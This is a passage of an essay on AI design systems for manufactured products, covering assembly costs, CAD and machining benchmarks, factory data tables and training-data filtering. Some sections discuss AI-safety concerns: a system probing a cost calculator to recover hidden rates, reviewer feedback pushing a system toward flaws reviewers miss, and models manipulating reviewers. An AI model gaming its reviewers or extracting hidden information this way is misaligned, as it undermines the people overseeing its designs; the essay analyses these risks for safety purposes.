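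Robotic assembly may need far fewer people, which is usually the reason for automating. Suppose a technician costs $60 an hour and looks after ten robot cells, each of which assembles a product every minute. The technician adds 10 cents to the cost of each product. If the cells break down so often that one technician can look after only two, that rises to 50 cents, which is nearly the 60 cents that hand assembly costs.

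The design system needs to know how many cells each technician can look after, and it can get that figure from a factory that already runs similar equipment. For a new kind of cell, nobody has the figure yet, and it will depend on how often the cell fails and how quickly technicians learn to fix it. The company may also depend on the equipment's maker for repairs and software, so the questions about a parts supplier's capability and conduct apply to that maker too.

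### Printing the product in one piece

3D printing is a stronger way to avoid using assemblers because it can remove the assembly itself. A printer builds an object in thin layers from a computer file, without a mould. It can make shapes that a mould or a cutter can't, so a designer can often combine several parts into one. It can also print a working hinge already assembled, by leaving a gap around the pin.

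3D printing can't combine every part of a product. Moving parts can sometimes be printed already in place, but most printers can't combine very different materials, and users must still be able to remove parts that need replacing. A printed pen would still need a steel spring and a refill, which a person or machine would have to insert.

Printing is also slow, and its cost per unit falls much less with volume than moulding's does. If a printed part costs $8 more than a moulded one, a $40,000 mould pays for itself after 5,000 units. Printing therefore suits complicated products that sell in small numbers, which are also the least likely to justify an automated assembly line.

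People do much of the remaining work, especially on metal parts. Many metal printers melt a fine powder with a laser, and operators have to load the powder, then recover and sieve what the laser didn't melt. Some powders are harmful to breathe or can catch fire, so operators need protective equipment. After printing, someone may have to cut away the supports that held the part up and machine any surface that needs a close fit. The designer has to leave openings for loose powder to come out and room for a tool to reach the supports, just as a design for manual assembly has to leave room for a screwdriver.

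A one-piece part can be harder to inspect than an assembled product because nobody can take it apart to look inside. A firm may need an X-ray scan to find a hidden crack or trapped powder. For aircraft parts and medical implants, regulators also want evidence that the process gives the same result every time. They may examine the powder, the machine settings and the operators' training. A firm that changes its powder supplier may have to repeat some tests.

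## Testing what current AI design systems know about making things

3D printing also gives a simple example of a manufacturing rule that software can follow. Each printed layer rests on the one below, so a surface that juts out too far sideways will droop. Many printers can manage without supports if every downward-facing surface slopes at least 45 degrees from the horizontal. If **n** is an arrow pointing straight out of the surface, **b** is an arrow pointing up from the printer's bed, and both have a length of 1, the rule is

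$$\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{b} \ \ge\ -\cos 45^\circ \approx -0.71$$

A vertical wall gives 0 and passes, while a flat ceiling gives −1 and fails. A surface that slopes at 50 degrees gives −0.64 and passes, but one at 40 degrees gives −0.77 and fails.

A *topology optimiser* can apply this rule while it designs a part. It starts with a block of material and the forces on it, then repeatedly moves material to where it carries the most load. Without manufacturing rules it tends to produce branching shapes with hollows that no cutter can reach, so engineers add limits on overhang, thickness and tool access. These limits contain almost no information about people. The 45-degree overhang limit is a fixed number, although whoever chose it had to decide how rough an underside was acceptable.

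Language models that write CAD programs learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including assembly instructions, complaints about products and advice on dealing with suppliers. They therefore contain information about people even when the task is to draw a bracket, so an optimiser is much closer to STEM AI than they are. If language models designed better products *because* of what they know about people, that would count against STEM AI, but existing tests mostly measure whether a system can produce the right shape.

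### Rules that depend on the factory

Whether a tool can reach a surface depends partly on which tools the factory owns. *BenDFM* (Ballegeer and Benoit, 2026) separates limits of this kind from those set by geometry alone. No milling machine can cut a sealed hollow inside a solid block, but a shop with a long enough drill can make a deep, narrow hole. The paper also distinguishes whether a factory can make a part at all from how much effort it takes.

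To study these limits, Ballegeer and Benoit generated 20,000 bent sheet-metal parts in software. A press bends sheet metal by pushing a *punch* down onto it over a grooved *die*, and the half-bent part must not hit either tool. Their software replays each bend in steps of five degrees and checks whether the part overlaps the tools. Because an operator can shift the part sideways, the software tries three positions along the punch and records a collision only if all three fail.

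The check uses one punch, one die and the order in which the software generated the bends. An operator might be able to make some of the parts that the dataset labels impossible by changing the order or using a narrower punch.

Even the size of the flat sheet depends on a number that isn't in the shape of the part. Metal stretches on the outside of a bend and compresses on the inside, so the length of sheet that a bend uses up is

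$$BA = \frac{\pi}{180}\,\theta\,(r + Kt)$$

where θ is the bend angle in degrees, *r* is the inside radius, *t* is the thickness and *K* depends on the material, usually lying between 0.3 and 0.5. For a 90-degree bend in 2 mm sheet with a 3 mm radius, this gives 5.65 mm if *K* is 0.3 and 6.28 mm if *K* is 0.5. Over four bends the difference adds up to 2.5 mm, enough to ruin most brackets. A shop can find its own *K* by bending a test strip and measuring it, and the designer then needs only the number.

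Ballegeer and Benoit trained neural networks to predict the software's results from the finished shape. The better network was right about tool collisions 76% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. It was right 82% of the time about whether the flattened part would overlap itself, which depends only on geometry. They conclude that factory-dependent properties are harder to learn. However, the two tests used different parts, with more bends in the overlap test, so the six-point gap may have other causes. The punch and die also never changed, so a description of the factory would not have helped the network, and the experiment can't measure how much a designer gains from knowing what tools a factory has.

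The dataset also includes a rough measure of the operator's work. The software adds up how far the part moves and turns between bends, and counts a *flip* whenever the part must turn more than 90 degrees. The network's predictions were off by 0.54 flips on average, compared with 0.98 for always guessing the mean. A designer can use this measure to reduce handling without modelling the worker. But to decide whether avoiding one flip is worth a more expensive bracket, somebody has to time a flip, or weigh the part and apply a lifting limit.

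### Getting the shape right

A CAD program is a list of instructions, such as drawing a circle, stretching it into a cylinder and cutting a hole through it. It is more useful than a picture because an engineer can change one dimension and run the program again.

*CADBench* (Doris, Sony and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven systems could reproduce 18,000 existing shapes. Each system received either pictures of the shape or a mesh, which describes the whole surface as small flat pieces. The main score is the volume the original and the copy share, divided by the volume they cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1. The best system, CADFit, scored 0.86 from clean meshes. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.41 from a single picture, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.16.

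CADFit, a specialised program that uses optimisation to fit a CAD model to a mesh, had more information than the general-purpose models, because a mesh contains the entire shape and a single picture hides the back. Doris and colleagues also gave the general-purpose models no tools and no chance to correct their programs. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a design system does better without human knowledge. Some specialised systems also performed badly with imperfect input: CADEvolve's score fell from 0.71 to 0.13 when the mesh was noisy, although CADFit's fell by only 0.05.

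Industrial parts are harder to score. *RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 12,632 factory automation tasks, such as mounting parts, and reports results for 1,745 single parts and 25 assemblies. The systems worked from written descriptions, engineering drawings, product photographs or rendered images. GPT-5.5 was the most reliable of nine language models on single parts. 93% of its programs produced a valid CAD model, but those models had an average overlap of only 0.38. Kimi K3 had the highest overlap, 0.45, but only 34% of its programs worked.

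These scores leave out the failed programs, whereas Doris and colleagues count them as zero, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Some of the low overlap is unavoidable, because a photograph doesn't show how deep a hole goes, and the reference model for most photographs is a reconstruction that CAD experts checked, not the manufacturer's own file.

A high overlap doesn't guarantee a usable part either. Suppose a bracket is a plate measuring 100 by 60 by 5 mm, with four 6 mm bolt holes. A copy without the holes would score 0.98 but couldn't be bolted to anything. Li and colleagues therefore also measure how well the surfaces match and have another language model judge whether the result looks like the intended product. They found that systems often missed fine structures or put components in the wrong place.

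For the assemblies, the researchers also let GPT-5.5 run its program, see the errors and revise it. All 25 programs then worked, compared with 21 without revision, and the average overlap rose from 0.21 to 0.28. The judge's average score fell from 76 to 69, perhaps partly because the first average leaves out the designs that failed, which were probably among the hardest.

Li and colleagues rescale each model to match the reference before measuring overlap. A bracket ten times too large could therefore score as well as one of the right size. Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani (2026) object to earlier tests for this reason in *CADSmith* and measure everything in millimetres.

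Their system also uses measurements to correct its own work. One language model writes the program, ordinary CAD software runs it and measures the result, and a second language model compares the measurements and some pictures with the request. If something is wrong, the system revises the program, up to five times. On 100 written descriptions that gave every dimension, the median overlap rose from 0.81 for a single attempt to 0.96 for the full system. The full system also planned the part and looked up documentation, so the gain can't be attributed to the measurements alone. *ReliCAD* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports valid models in 99.8% of cases and an overlap of 0.88 from a similar approach. In both systems, the CAD software gives feedback about geometry and none about people.

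### Getting the parts to fit together

*MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing assembly. It gives language models specifications for 106 designs, including chairs, tables and business card holders. Each specification includes the intended use, the manufacturing method, a range for the dimensions and a list of which components connect to which. The tests check whether the model's program runs, the solids are valid, and the right components are present and correctly connected. A language model then judges from drawings whether the design looks functional and stable.

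GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the test, passed every check on 61 of the 106 designs. GPT-5.5 passed on 37, Claude Opus 4.7 on 25 and the much older GPT-4o on two. Dong and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the others through a different service, so part of its lead might come from the setup. Nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's programs ran, and 95 of its designs were geometrically valid. More of its designs failed on the connections and the other checks than on code that didn't work.

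Where the software could measure the gap between two parts, GPT-6 Astra's gaps differed from the reference by an average of 0.33 mm. That might not matter much in a wooden chair, but it is more than three times the ±0.10 mm allowed on the 20 mm peg in the earlier tolerance example. A peg that should have 0.2 mm of clearance won't go in if the gap is 0.33 mm too small. The specifications include a permitted range for each gap, but Dong and colleagues report only the average error, not how many gaps were within range.

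They also don't test whether any assembly order would work. A design could pass even if the last component couldn't be moved into place. Nobody has built the reference designs to check them.

| Test | Tasks | Result | Does it score assembly? | Does it score tolerances? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doris and colleagues | 18,000 shapes | Overlap of 0.86 from meshes, 0.41 from single pictures | No | No |
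| Li and colleagues | 1,745 parts and 25 assemblies | Up to 93% of programs for parts worked; overlap of 0.45 at best | Only visible placement | No, and not size either |
| Barkley and colleagues | 100 parts | Median overlap of 0.96 | No | No, but it does score size |
| Dong and colleagues | 106 designs | 61 passed every check | Components and connections, but not the order of assembly | Only the average error in clearance |

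None of these four tests scores cost or sourcing. A system could specify a titanium business card holder with a custom screw from a single supplier and lose no marks for the expense.

A related benchmark, *CADEngBench* (2026), tests what happens when an engineer changes a dimension. It includes simulations of how parts respond to forces, in which some families of parts that looked right responded differently from the reference design. These simulations help judge whether a part will be strong enough, but they test its physical behavior rather than how it would be made.

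### Planning how to machine a part

A designer can produce a correct drawing without knowing how to make the part. One way to test for that knowledge is to ask for a machining plan, which must specify how to hold the metal, which tools to use and what to cut first.

In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (2025), Karvonen, an AI researcher and former machinist, asked language models how to make a small brass part on a lathe and a milling machine. Most couldn't describe the part accurately from its picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the part's main features in about one attempt in four, but its plans still contained serious mistakes. It often proposed clamping one end of the part in a block and then rotating the block to drill a hole in that same end, even though the block would still cover the spot to be drilled.

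The part was also more than ten times as long as it was wide, so it would bend or vibrate as the tool pushed against it. Gemini tended to overlook this. When Karvonen mentioned it, the model suggested supporting the free end, which could make such a thin brass part bow. An experienced machinist might instead start with a much thicker bar, 3/4 inch across for a 3/16 inch part, and cut it to its final diameter in one deep pass, so that the tool always pushes against metal that the thick bar still supports.

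Karvonen attributes the failures mainly to missing data. Machinists learn such tricks from a mentor and rarely write them down, because teaching someone in person is quicker. He adds that training a model on real machines would be expensive, because one mistake can cause thousands of dollars of damage.

However, some of the knowledge that people pass on by hand is about physics and geometry rather than people. The thick-bar trick works because a round bar's resistance to bending rises with the fourth power of its diameter, so a bar four times as thick is 256 times as stiff. A physics simulator could reveal that without modelling a machinist, and the blocked hole is likewise a matter of geometry. A STEM AI could in principle learn most of what Gemini lacked, and Karvonen himself notes that software can accurately simulate most operations on computer-controlled machines.

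By 2026, the models were better at this. *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, by a mechanical engineer and co-founder of the company Amodo who signs only as Andy, tested models on drawings of two parts to be made on a lathe. The models had to list the operations in a fixed format, and software checked each plan against 30 to 50 requirements for the order of operations, the choice of tools and the positions of the cuts. The models sometimes produced a workable plan for the simpler part, but no plan for the harder one was fully correct.

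Most plans had to pass every check to be usable, because one mistake tends to spoil later steps. If the plan omits the support for the end of a long part, the metal bends and every later cut is the wrong size. A few mistakes were harmless, such as choosing a chuck that works but takes longer to set up. The models sometimes left out a step they had used correctly elsewhere, and asking them to review their own plans didn't raise their scores.

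They did some things well. All of them rejected a bar that was long enough for the part but left only 5 mm for holding it and cutting it off. They also aimed fairly consistently for the middle of the tolerance, which Andy counts as correct. That is right for a single part, but tool wear can make a different target better on a long run, so the same plan might score lower in a test with a batch of 500 parts.

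These results don't establish the limits of current models. Anthropic has since replaced Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the lathe test, with stronger ones. Two parts are also too few to estimate how often a model would succeed in an ordinary machine shop, and nobody used the plans to cut metal.

Andy suspects that machine shops' old drawings and the programs that made the parts are valuable training data. They would need to be used with care, because a model trained on the lathe programs at Pratt & Whitney, for example, would miss the unrecorded corrections that operators made between cuts.

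### Reviewing a design and estimating its cost

A language model can also review someone else's design. *DesignQA*, one of the tests covered in the survey *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), has 1,449 questions about engineering requirements. A model has to find a rule in a long document, recognise the components the rule refers to and check whether a design complies. The survey also covers FDM-Bench, which tests knowledge of a common kind of plastic 3D printing, partly by having models find faults in a printer's instructions. The models tested on FDM-Bench include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are too old for the results to show much about what a system can do in late 2026.

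A reviewer can check a design against a written rule, such as a minimum gap around a bolt, without knowing anything about workers' hands. But without that knowledge, it can't tell whether the rule still suits the factory, and the same is true of the advice to work from above.

Other reviewers learn from examples. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-Based Tolerance-Aware Manufacturability Assessment Integrating Design-for-Manufacturing Principles* (2026) describes a neural network that considers tolerances as well as dimensions and can indicate which of them count against a design. The network initially gave a test part with several typical beginners' mistakes a 0.4% probability of being manufacturable. Successive corrections raised that to 2.2% and then 13%, before further changes led to a final design. This feedback could guide the designer, but a higher probability shows only that the network rates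 the new version as more manufacturable. Someone would have to make both versions to find out whether the new one is easier to make in a shop.

Networks like this need examples of failure, which factories rarely keep. Ballegeer and Benoit point out that industrial records consist almost entirely of parts that a firm managed to make, usually after improving the design. A network trained on these records would have few examples of bad designs and might overestimate the chance that a new design can be made. They therefore generated their bent parts in software, and half of the parts for the collision test had collisions.

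Cost records have the same bias, and they also depend on where the firm made the parts. A network that learns to predict total cost from the records of a factory that pays $36 an hour mixes the wage in with everything else that affects cost, so it has no single number to change when production moves to a factory that pays $3.60. The network would probably keep recommending snap fits even where lower wages had made screws the cheaper option. A formula with a separate labour rate avoids this problem, even if it is less accurate for the original factory.

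People who use these tools report a similar difficulty with unfamiliar work. For *Can Artificial Intelligence Accelerate Technological Progress?*, Nelson, Olugbade and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 academics in the United States who used AI or machine learning in research on manufacturing or materials. The interviewees said the tools saved time and money but were unreliable without plenty of existing data. These are opinions rather than test results, and most concern models of materials and processes. Still, a firm has the least data of its own when it makes a new product in a new factory.

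In *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing* (2026), Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim review how manufacturers and researchers use language models, including in work on manufacturability. They found too little attention to checking the output and to human oversight in most approaches. They propose using human feedback and live factory data to correct the model's suggestions, but they present this as a way to organise future research and haven't tested it.

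### Does knowing about people improve the design?

None of these tests compares two designers that differ only in what they know about people, or the same designer with and without data from the shop floor. The closest is probably the comparison in CADSmith, where the full system received extra information and did better, but that information was about the shape of the part.

The tests also give a language model little chance to benefit from knowing about people, because the task's writer has usually supplied the information that such knowledge would provide. Dong and colleagues give a range for a chair's dimensions, so the model doesn't have to work out how high people like to sit. Barkley and colleagues give every dimension in millimetres. Andy told the models which bars of metal were available. When a model fails despite having this information, the most likely reason is that it is bad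 at geometry or planning.

Scoring against a reference design can also penalize a design that is easier to assemble. Suppose a model merges two components in a specification, which saves the assembler ten seconds. Boothroyd and Dewhurst would approve, but the design would lose marks in Dong and colleagues' test for a missing component. A test of DFMA would have to let the designer change the number of parts and then score the result by what it cost to make.

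Testing a STEM AI on the existing benchmarks wouldn't settle the matter either. It might do badly on written descriptions because it had read too little ordinary English to understand the request, and its score then wouldn't measure its skill as a designer. Drawings and tables of requirements would be fairer, since both kinds of system could use them.

A better experiment would train two otherwise similar systems, one with information about people in its training data and one without, and have both design the same small pump for the same factory. Each system would produce one design with tables of handling times, labour rates and approved suppliers, and one without. The factory would then build a few hundred pumps from each of the four designs and record the assembly time, faults and total cost. If the system trained with information about people did better only when neither system had the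 tables, a firm could supply the tables instead of that training data. If it still did better when both had the tables, the firm would need to find out what information the tables lacked.

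## Supplying facts about people from outside, and judging the result

If tables can replace what a design system would otherwise learn about people, somebody has to fill them in and decide how the system may use them. A firm can supply the facts in four main ways, which differ in how much information they give the system about the people the numbers describe.

The simplest way to supply these facts is a fixed table of handling times, labour rates, stock sizes and lifting limits. The system can read every entry, so it can weigh a part that takes longer to handle against a more expensive mould. It usually has no information about whose work the engineers timed, how long ago, or whether those workers wore gloves.

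A rule file from the factory holds only limits, such as 40 mm of clear space around each bolt or no part heavier than 5 kg. People at the factory weighed speed, strain and cost to set these limits, but the file doesn't include their reasoning. It therefore doesn't show that a 5.1 kg part would be only slightly harder to lift, and the design system might switch to titanium to save the last 100 grams.

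A separate calculator receives a design and returns a cost or a verdict. It can contain a wage forecast or a model of how tired workers respond, which the design system never reads. But a system that can submit unlimited designs can work out much of what the calculator contains. If one extra second of assembly raises the cost from $2.06 to $2.07, labour costs $36 an hour. If the cost is a fixed charge plus 30 quantities, each multiplied by its own rate, the system can recover every rate from 31 well-chosen designs. The firm can make this harder by rounding the answers and limiting queries.

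A manufacturing engineer can answer questions that nobody foresaw and notice when a question is wrong. The replies also show the system what worries the engineer and which explanations work, and the system's questions can influence the engineer. The firm can limit this exchange by allowing only numbers or choices from a list as answers, and by having someone else approve the design.

| Method | What the system learns about people | What it misses |
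|---|---|---|
| Fixed table | Every stored time, limit and price | Who the figures describe, and when they stop applying |
| Rule file | Where the factory draws the line | Reasons, and the cost of being near the line |
| Calculator | Whatever it can work out from the answers | Why one design costs more than another |
| Engineer | Judgement, worries and ways of arguing | Little, if it asks the right questions |

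Somebody still has to check a model of tired workers if it is in a calculator instead of the design system. The check should be easier there, because the calculator does one job and engineers can compare its answers with stopwatch measurements.

### How chip designers manage without knowing the factory

Computer chips provide the best case for this kind of separation. Many chip companies own no factory and send their designs to a *foundry*, a company that makes chips for others. Their designers may never learn how many technicians the foundry employs or what it pays them, but they do get a *process design kit*, a set of files that describes what the foundry can make and how the result will behave.

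The kit's *design rules* give limits such as the narrowest wire, the smallest gap between two wires and how far a piece of metal must extend past a contact. Its *device models* are equations that predict the current through a transistor at given voltages, with constants that the foundry fitted to measurements of test chips. A designer draws a circuit, simulates it with the device models, and then lays out the shapes for each layer of the chip. Software checks that every shape meets the design rules and that the layout matches the circuit. It then calculates the resistance and capacitance that the wires add, and the designer simulates the circuit again with those included. If everything passes, the designer sends the layout to the foundry.

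No two transistors are identical, so the models come in slow, typical and fast versions, called *corners*. Suppose a signal has to pass through 23 logic gates in 250 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). At a typical 10 picoseconds a gate, it takes 230 and arrives in time. If gates at the slow corner take 15% longer, it takes about 265 and the chip fails. The designer has to remove some gates, but doesn't need to know whether a slow batch comes from a drifting furnace or a technician's choice of settings, because the corner covers both with a fixed number.

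The foundry also works to keep the kit accurate by measuring test structures on its wafers and adjusting the equipment when the results approach the kit's limits. Nobody promises to keep a chart that lists 1.13 seconds for picking up a part accurate, and a contract factory would struggle to make that promise because it can't adjust an assembly worker the way a foundry adjusts a furnace.

Even a good kit leaves out the price, the delivery date and how much capacity a busy foundry will give a small customer. For the most advanced processes, the kit isn't enough for the design work either. For years, foundries printed patterns several times smaller than the wavelength of the light they used, so whether a shape printed correctly depended on its neighbours as well as its own width. Simple rules could not capture this, and the number of rules grew. Newer machines use a much shorter wavelength but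 have more trouble with random defects.

Designers also have to start before an advanced process is finished. Their early kits are based partly on simulation, and a later version can force them to redraw a block. Designers and foundry staff therefore try out small pieces of circuit together, a practice called *design-technology co-optimisation*. The designers point out which rules waste the most space, and the foundry's engineers estimate how many more chips would fail if they relaxed those rules.

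That conversation suggests that a file is inadequate while the process is still changing. The process is always changing to some extent at a contract factory that sets up a new line for every product. Most of the conversation is about physics, though, so it isn't evidence that a chip designer has to understand workers.

### When the table is wrong

A table is reliable only for the parts and conditions that someone measured, but a design system is most useful when it proposes something new. Suppose the system proposes holding a pump's cover shut with a kind of stretchy band nobody at the factory has fitted before. The Boothroyd-Dewhurst charts have codes for flexible parts, so the system will find a time for fitting the band, but that time may be badly wrong.

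The remedy is to store a valid range with each entry and have the system prompt for a measurement when a design falls outside it. Measuring often takes little effort. If a worker fits a mock-up of the band 20 times, and the times have a standard deviation of 20%, the average is accurate to within about 9% for that worker. The firm would need to time several people to learn about the crew.

But a range for each feature doesn't cover every combination. Ten yes-or-no features, such as slippery, heavy or hidden from view, have 1,024 combinations, and nobody will have timed most of them. A design made mainly of unfamiliar operations would need so many measurements that the table would save little work. A system that had read everything written about rubber bands would also have to guess how long this job takes. It might guess better, but the firm would still have to time the job before relying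 on the answer.

Errors inside the range also cause trouble, because an optimiser that picks the lowest estimated assembly time tends to pick a design whose time was underestimated. Suppose every design would actually take 60 seconds to assemble, and each estimate contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of six seconds. The lowest estimate will average about 51 seconds among ten designs and about 41 among 1,000, but the chosen design will still take 60.

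In practice, different designs contain the same errors. If someone has entered 1.5 seconds for a clip that takes 5.5, the system underestimates assembly time by four seconds per clip, and it may put ten of them in the product because clips seem faster to assemble than they are.

The firm can protect itself by timing the operations in the winning design, starting with those it uses unusually often. A new measurement doesn't contain the table's error, so engineers can correct the entry and run the search again. This is much harder to do with a neural network's model of human behaviour, because the network has no list of entries to correct. Timing also misses some problems, such as an operation that is fast but strains the wrist after six months.

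### When reviewers keep rejecting designs

Review can also lead a system to produce more of the flaws that reviewers miss, even if the system starts with no information about the reviewers. Suppose half of its designs are sound, 40% have a flaw that reviewers catch nine times in ten, and 10% have a flaw that they catch one time in ten. If reviewers pass every sound design, about 14% of the designs they approve will have the flaw they usually miss. If developers then adjust the system to produce more designs like the approved ones, that flaw will become more common than it was at the start.

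Kumar and Garrabrant reply that this pressure is weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, and a rough count supports them. A "pass" or "fail" verdict contains at most one bit of information, so 50 rounds of review reveal at most 50 bits about the reviewers, which is very little compared with what a model could learn from a library of human writing. But written comments reveal far more, and the reply also fails if developers feed thousands of verdicts straight into training, because the pressure then acts inside the system.

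A firm can reduce the problem by sending the system measurements instead of opinions. For example, a reviewer can report that "the screwdriver hits the rib 12 mm above the screw" rather than "this looks awkward", which describes the reviewer's reaction rather than the bracket. The firm can also keep a second group of reviewers whose verdicts never reach the system or its developers. If the first group approves 90% of designs and the second only 60%, the system has probably adapted to the first group's habits.

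### What the numbers reveal about people

Kumar and Garrabrant's warning about tasks that only seem independent of people applies to tables too. A capable system could draw quite a few conclusions from an ordinary factory's data:

| Fact in the data | What a system could infer |
|---|---|
| Holding a part in place adds four seconds | Workers don't have a spare hand |
| The lifting limit falls for longer shifts | Workers get tired |
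| Each doubling of output cuts the time by 20% | Workers, or their managers, learn |
| Overtime costs half as much again | People want to be paid more for longer hours |
| The buyer must pick the parts to inspect | Suppliers sometimes hide the bad ones |

The last row, which comes from a purchasing rule rather than a time or a price, shows the most about how people deceive each other. A firm should therefore be more careful with its procedures than with its handling times.

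*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that, in earlier experiments, language models could learn a concept from training examples even when no single example was enough to identify it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) likewise cites evidence that language models can infer a hidden value from clues scattered across their training data. Those models had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, which presumably helped. A system trained only on engineering data would have less knowledge to connect the clues to.

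The firm can blur the data with little loss of accuracy. If it rounds each handling time to the nearest half second, the total for 50 operations will typically be off by only about one second. It can also remove names, places and dates, and combine wages with overhead. The remaining data is mostly about hands, backs and pay, and is of limited use for persuading a design reviewer.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

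All of this assumes that the system starts out knowing little about people. Developers can try to limit that knowledge by filtering the training data, and several recent experiments tested how well filtering works. These experiments removed medicine, virology or chess skills, not knowledge of people, so their results apply here only by analogy.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models lacked the targeted knowledge, performed as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data, and resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject. But when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, they answered well.

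That result is useful because a design system that has never learned handling times can still use a table of them, but it is also worrying because the system can equally use a supplier's angry email pasted into the same request.

Filtering can be more precise than this. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical words and phrases rather than whole documents. They estimate that a model trained on unfiltered data could match their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text using 7,000 times less computing. When they removed whole documents, the factor was only about 30. They warn that much larger models might still pick up a skill from a few examples in a prompt.

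A model can also learn part of a skill from training data that doesn't include that skill. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on games without any checks. When one of these models was first given a position in check, the legal reply it rated most likely was the move actually played in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models with normal training. In a related test, a model that was never trained on replies to check learned which moves were good but not that it had to escape, and it put about half of its probability on moves that left its king in check.

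When Marosi and Antal restored the missing training, their chess models acquired the skill with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3% to 7.5% counting the steps that restarted training. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn an artificial rule of equal difficulty, so they had evidently already learned something about the real rule. Recovering the skill also took less data as the models improved. By analogy, a system that becomes very good at the rest of engineering might need only a little data to become good at predicting assemblers.

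The closest thing to a STEM AI in these experiments is a protein model, which is trained on amino acid sequences and no human prose. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of such models. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting others. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing. *DETER* (2026) reports that suppressing a subject during training takes substantially more retraining to undo than filtering does.

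The ease of recovering removed knowledge matters most when outsiders can retrain the model. A firm that controls its own design system can choose not to retrain it, but it would have to monitor what the system reads at work. Information about people would also be much harder to filter out of the training data than information about viruses, because people appear in nearly everything, including a lathe manual that warns operators to keep their fingers clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Knowledge of people is broad, but the main worry is manipulation, which is a behaviour, so filtering may work less well against it.

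### Is it worth losing oversight?

Even if developers could keep a system ignorant of people, they might regret it. Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, debated this in a conversation published in 2021. Both thought a system that models people is closer to manipulating them, but they disagreed about how much to give up to avoid that risk.

Since the 2019 essay, Garrabrant's main reason had become the difficulty of inspection. He thought developers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he had much less hope that they could tell whether a system thinking about people is trying to help those people or manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would be easier to check.

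Shah replied that the task mainly determines how much a system models people. A physics system trained on human feedback, for example, still wouldn't learn much about people. Garrabrant answered that this depends on the feedback. The system may learn little about the judges if they judge only its results, but if they also judge its reasoning, their comments reveal a good deal about how people think. Shah accepted this for physics. He guessed, with a number he admitted to making up, that feedback on reasoning might increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold, but add perhaps 1% to a system for sales.

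But without that feedback, the system has to discover by trial and error how to reason, and it may arrive at methods that nobody understands. Garrabrant agreed that this was a real risk, different in kind from manipulation, and wanted researchers to work on both approaches because neither satisfied him. Shah thought the approach with human oversight was far more likely to succeed. He also expected a STEM-only system to be safer when somewhat smarter than people but more frightening when vastly smarter, because it could then learn about people quickly if it had a reason to.

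Product design suits Garrabrant's approach relatively well. The firm can judge most results with a stopwatch, a gauge or a leak test, without relying on anyone's opinion, so it loses less by not commenting on the system's reasoning. It loses more when results arrive late. If a seal might fail in its eighth year, the firm will want to know why the system chose it, and software that checks the stress and chemistry calculations can provide only part of the answer.

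### A review procedure

A reviewer can decide how much a particular design system needs to know by working through five steps:

1. List everything the design must satisfy, including cost, supply and repair as well as strength and fit.
2. Give each requirement a level of human content: none, a fixed number, a table, a response model or a strategic model.
3. Look for a lower level that would lead to the same design. A change of shape, a contract or somebody else's forecast can often replace a prediction.
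4. Write down where each number or table is valid, and what would end its validity.
5. Build a trial batch with the people and machines that will do the real work, after deciding which results would send the design back.

The third step usually saves the most. If no plausible value of a fact would change the design, the system doesn't need that fact.

### A bracket printed in-house

Suppose a company wants 20 plastic brackets to hold a sensor on one of its own machines, and will make them on its own 3D printer.

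| Requirement | Lowest level that works | Where it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Carry 50 newtons | None, if the load is known | This plastic and printing direction |
| Print without drooping | Fixed number: 45-degree overhang limit | This printer and its usual settings |
| Survive a technician tightening the screws | Fixed number: a strong person's torque with a hand tool | No power tools |
| Leave room for the screwdriver and hand | Table of tool and hand sizes | The company's usual tools |

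Nothing here needs a response model or an exact labour rate. Suppose one version of the bracket needs supports that take five minutes to cut away, while another avoids them by using 43 cents more in plastic and printer time. The second version is cheaper whenever labour costs more than about $5.20 an hour, so a firm can choose that version without telling the system whether it pays $20 or $40.

For the trial, the company could print three brackets, have a technician fit them and then load them until they break. If all three broke at around 200 newtons, that would be much more reassuring than if they merely held 50, which would prove little because it could easily happen even if a third of all brackets were weak. The review has to start again if the company changes the plastic or buys another printer.

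### A 40-part pump from a contract factory

Now suppose the company wants 2,000 pumps a year, each with 40 parts, and a contract factory will assemble them. Several requirements begin at a higher level:

| Requirement | Level at first | What the design system receives | What ends its validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble in 300 seconds once workers have practice | Table | Handling and insertion times | Gloves, or an unfamiliar kind of part |
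| Fit the seal the right way round | Response model of mistakes | A rule that the seal must fit only one way | A softer seal that workers can force |
| Hold the bore to ±0.01 mm | Table | The mean and spread of the factory's grinder | A new machine, or new rules for correcting it |
| Keep early pumps affordable | Response model of learning | A fixed price per pump | A design change, or the end of the contract |
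| Keep deliveries coming when the factory is busy | Strategic model | Approved sources and a stock target | A change in the factory's orders or owners |

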